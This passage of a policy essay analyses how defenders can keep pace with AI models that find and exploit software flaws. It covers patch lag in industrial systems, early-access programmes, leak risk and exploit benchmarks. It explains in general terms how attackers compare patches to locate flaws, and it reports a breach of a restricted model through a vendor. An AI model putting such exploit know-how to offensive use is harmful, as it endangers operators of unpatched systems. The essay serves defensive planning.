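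In industrial systems, the bottleneck is installing updates. Operators in the TXOne survey most often blamed a lack of staff or expertise (48%) and the risk of downtime (47%). A water company can't restart its pumps whenever a supplier releases an update, and an engineer may have to test the update on spare equipment first. The survey predates Mythos, so some operators may now install updates faster.

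Some equipment never gets a patch because its maker has closed or no longer supports it, so no lag is long enough to fix it. Finding its flaws still helps an owner who can respond in another way, such as disconnecting it from the internet, allowing only a few known computers to contact it, or replacing it. IAPS noted that Glasswing's original membership did not appear to include major makers of industrial equipment such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Anthropic invited power and water organisations in June. On 8 October, four weeks before Moonshot published its weights, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that sends models and engineers to the defenders of industrial systems, who generally need the most time.

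### How a patch informs attackers

An attacker can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed, and work out what the change prevents. In open-source projects, anyone can read the change directly. This saves the attacker from searching the whole program, and everyone who has not yet installed the update is still exposed.

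Defenders used to have a fairly long time to patch a flaw because writing an exploit took skill. IAPS, citing the public tracker Zero Day Clock, reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The 2026 figure may exaggerate the drop. If the tracker groups flaws by year of disclosure, those from 2026 had been public for less than four months, so the average omits any that attackers exploit later. It also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody ever exploits.

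Even so, a normal update schedule would protect fewer operators if the first exploit appeared within hours instead of weeks. The table shows how many would still be exposed when it appeared, assuming operators install the patch at times spread evenly over their update cycle.

| Update cycle | Exploit after 23 days | Exploit after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 23% | 97% |
| Quarterly | 75% | 99% |

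With a 20-hour exploit, switching from quarterly to monthly updates barely changes how many operators are exposed at first, but it ends the exposure two months sooner.

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and its patch, so it measures much of the ability to turn a patch into an exploit. Kimi K3 completed none of the benchmark's exploits in July, so an attacker limited to open models could learn where a browser flaw was and still fail to use it. That had changed by November for less hardened software. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's own tasks based on recently disclosed flaws. A patch that was fairly safe to publish in July may therefore be more dangerous to publish now.

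People who find flaws try to limit what they reveal. Anthropic normally publishes details 90 days after discovering a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A plant that updates quarterly could therefore install the patch a month and a half after the details become public. Before it publishes the details, Anthropic releases only a hash, a short code computed from the report that lets outsiders check later that the report has not changed. The hash partly answers Schneier's complaint about secrecy, but critics must still wait months to check the evidence.

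Maintainers sometimes release a security fix without saying that it is one. This attracts less attention from attackers, but it also gives operators no reason to install the fix quickly. The curl project, by contrast, has accepted low- and medium-severity security reports only in public since 26 October, to cope with the large number it receives. Attackers can therefore read these reports before a fix exists.

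So far, attackers have made little visible use of Glasswing's findings. VulnCheck tracked 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. The historical rate of 5 to 6% would predict 22 to 27. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous, but many of the records are only months old, and some users will have installed the patches before anyone tried an attack. The low number is reassuring about the period before November, when the strongest models were still restricted, but it is weak evidence about the period after.

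### Choosing when to give access

A developer can decide how long defenders wait for access, though it cannot control when a rival publishes a similar model. Getting access a month sooner helps a defender as much as the rival's model arriving a month later. This is a strong reason to widen early access well beyond the 200 or so organisations that Glasswing had invited by June.

Wider access also makes leaks more likely. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 40% with 50 members to 87% with 200, and a leak is practically certain with a thousand. Just Security reports that a group has already got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, and that the Trump administration was reportedly resisting a plan to admit 70 more organisations.

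Products like Claude Security reduce this risk because someone who steals a login gets lists of flaws and fixes rather than a model that will carry out attacks on request. Some risk remains, since a dishonest customer could upload a copy of a popular open-source program and receive a list of its unrepaired flaws. That list is still much less useful than direct access to the model, and Anthropic can close the account. This kind of product looks like the best compromise for most businesses, but experts who test exploits still need the model itself.

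Restricting the model for longer would give the first members more time to make repairs before its public release. In May Anthropic argued that it had to restrict the model because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. But at the open-source repair rate, another month of restriction would produce only about a hundred more patches. Restriction also gives no protection against attackers who can download an equally good model.

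Early access also favours large firms. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly technology companies that already had strong security teams, and IAPS notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. Just Security expects many schools, hospitals and utilities to move their systems to a few big providers that have early access. Anthropic can reply that those providers' software runs almost everywhere, so one repair at Microsoft protects millions of customers who could never have found the flaw. This is a good reason to admit Microsoft first, but it doesn't justify limiting access to large providers, because Microsoft won't repair a hospital's specialised software or its forgotten servers.

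Releasing a model to everyone on the same day would treat large and small defenders alike. It would also let independent researchers look for flaws that no member of a programme has a reason to examine. GPT-5.5 offers some support for this policy, since no catastrophe followed its general release in April, but it had safeguards and was weaker at exploits than Mythos Preview. A simultaneous release without safeguards would leave defenders no time to prepare, and even the fastest defender in the earlier table needs a month.

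Filters make a simultaneous release safer, and Anthropic relied on them when it released Fable 5 in June. But they also mean that a technician at a small company gets refusals for ordinary security work. Vetting can solve this for people who have time to apply, so filters and vetting work better together than alone.

A developer could also work backwards from the date it expects an open model to match its own. If defenders need R days and the match is expected on date M, they need access by M − R. For Mythos Preview, the search of the example plant's software had to start by 16 June, while the online service could have waited until 6 October. This approach gives early access to the defenders who need it most and avoids restricting the model after restriction has stopped working.

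Its weakness is that nobody knows M in advance. With a lag of four to seven months, an open match for Mythos Preview could have come any time from early August to early November. Moonshot's match came sooner than Anthropic had forecast in June. IAPS did better by assuming a seven-month lag and so expecting Chinese models of that level by November or sooner. Given this uncertainty, a developer can plan for the earliest plausible date. If the match comes later, slow defenders get more time than they needed.

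For the newest models, defensive work has to start almost immediately. An open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra as early as mid-March 2027. To finish by then, a plant that needs 142 days would have had to start in late October, three weeks before OpenAI released Astra. Even if the match takes seven months, the plant has to start by late January.

The order in which defenders get access matters as much as the date. In 2026 the companies that could install fixes fastest got the model first, and the dedicated programme for industrial systems came last. Starting with the makers of widely used software made sense because everyone else depends on their patches. But Anthropic could also have invited the makers and operators of slow-to-update equipment in April. This would have added relatively few organisations, and so relatively little risk of a leak.

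### Defence after the model is public

Defenders keep some advantages after attackers get an equally strong model. A repair lasts and protects against every attacker, whichever model they use. Defenders can also search their own source code before releasing a product, while attackers often have only the finished program. Defenders with access to the newest closed models can keep searching with a model months ahead of any open one.

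An earlier search protects defenders more when the attacker's model finds the same flaws as theirs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each model finds 60. If both models find the same 60, a defender who has installed every fix is safe from the attacker's model. If they find flaws independently, the attacker still finds about 24 of the remaining 40. The many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest that similar models tend to find the same bugs, although some of these may be a single crash that Anthropic logged twice. The curl project's experience also suggests that repeated searching can remove most of the serious flaws from a well-maintained program.

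Attackers can also choose the organisation that updates most slowly, and they don't have to test whether their work breaks anything. For at least the next year or two, the balance between attack and defence will probably vary widely between organisations. Companies that own their code and can update it quickly may end up safer than before Mythos, while organisations that depend on slow suppliers or unsupported machines become easier to attack. Anthropic said in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

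Epoch AI likewise concluded that wide access to models like Mythos Preview would require much faster patching. Official advice puts at least as much weight on measures that work when a patch is late or missing. AISI relays the NCSC's advice to invest in basic security and use AI for defence. Anthropic points to controls that the NCSC and the US standards agency NIST recommend, such as safer default settings, a login step beyond the password, and detailed logs for spotting intruders. After GPT-6.2 Astra's results in December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin.

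These measures are especially valuable to an organisation that never had early access, because it can start them without a restricted model or a supplier's patch. They would also have made AISI's simulated networks harder to attack, since none had a team watching the logs. But they don't stop every attack. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices, and both Astra models still took it over.

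Governments can also help defenders decide what to repair first. The US has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on flaws that AI finds. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much, but they thought the clearinghouse could help organisations set priorities. IAPS recommends going further, with a version of Glasswing for industrial equipment led by the US national laboratories, public money for open-source repairs, and renewed funding for the centre that helps state and local governments with cyber defence. Its proposals would put more of the money into repairing flaws and installing the fixes, where the 2026 programmes made the least progress.
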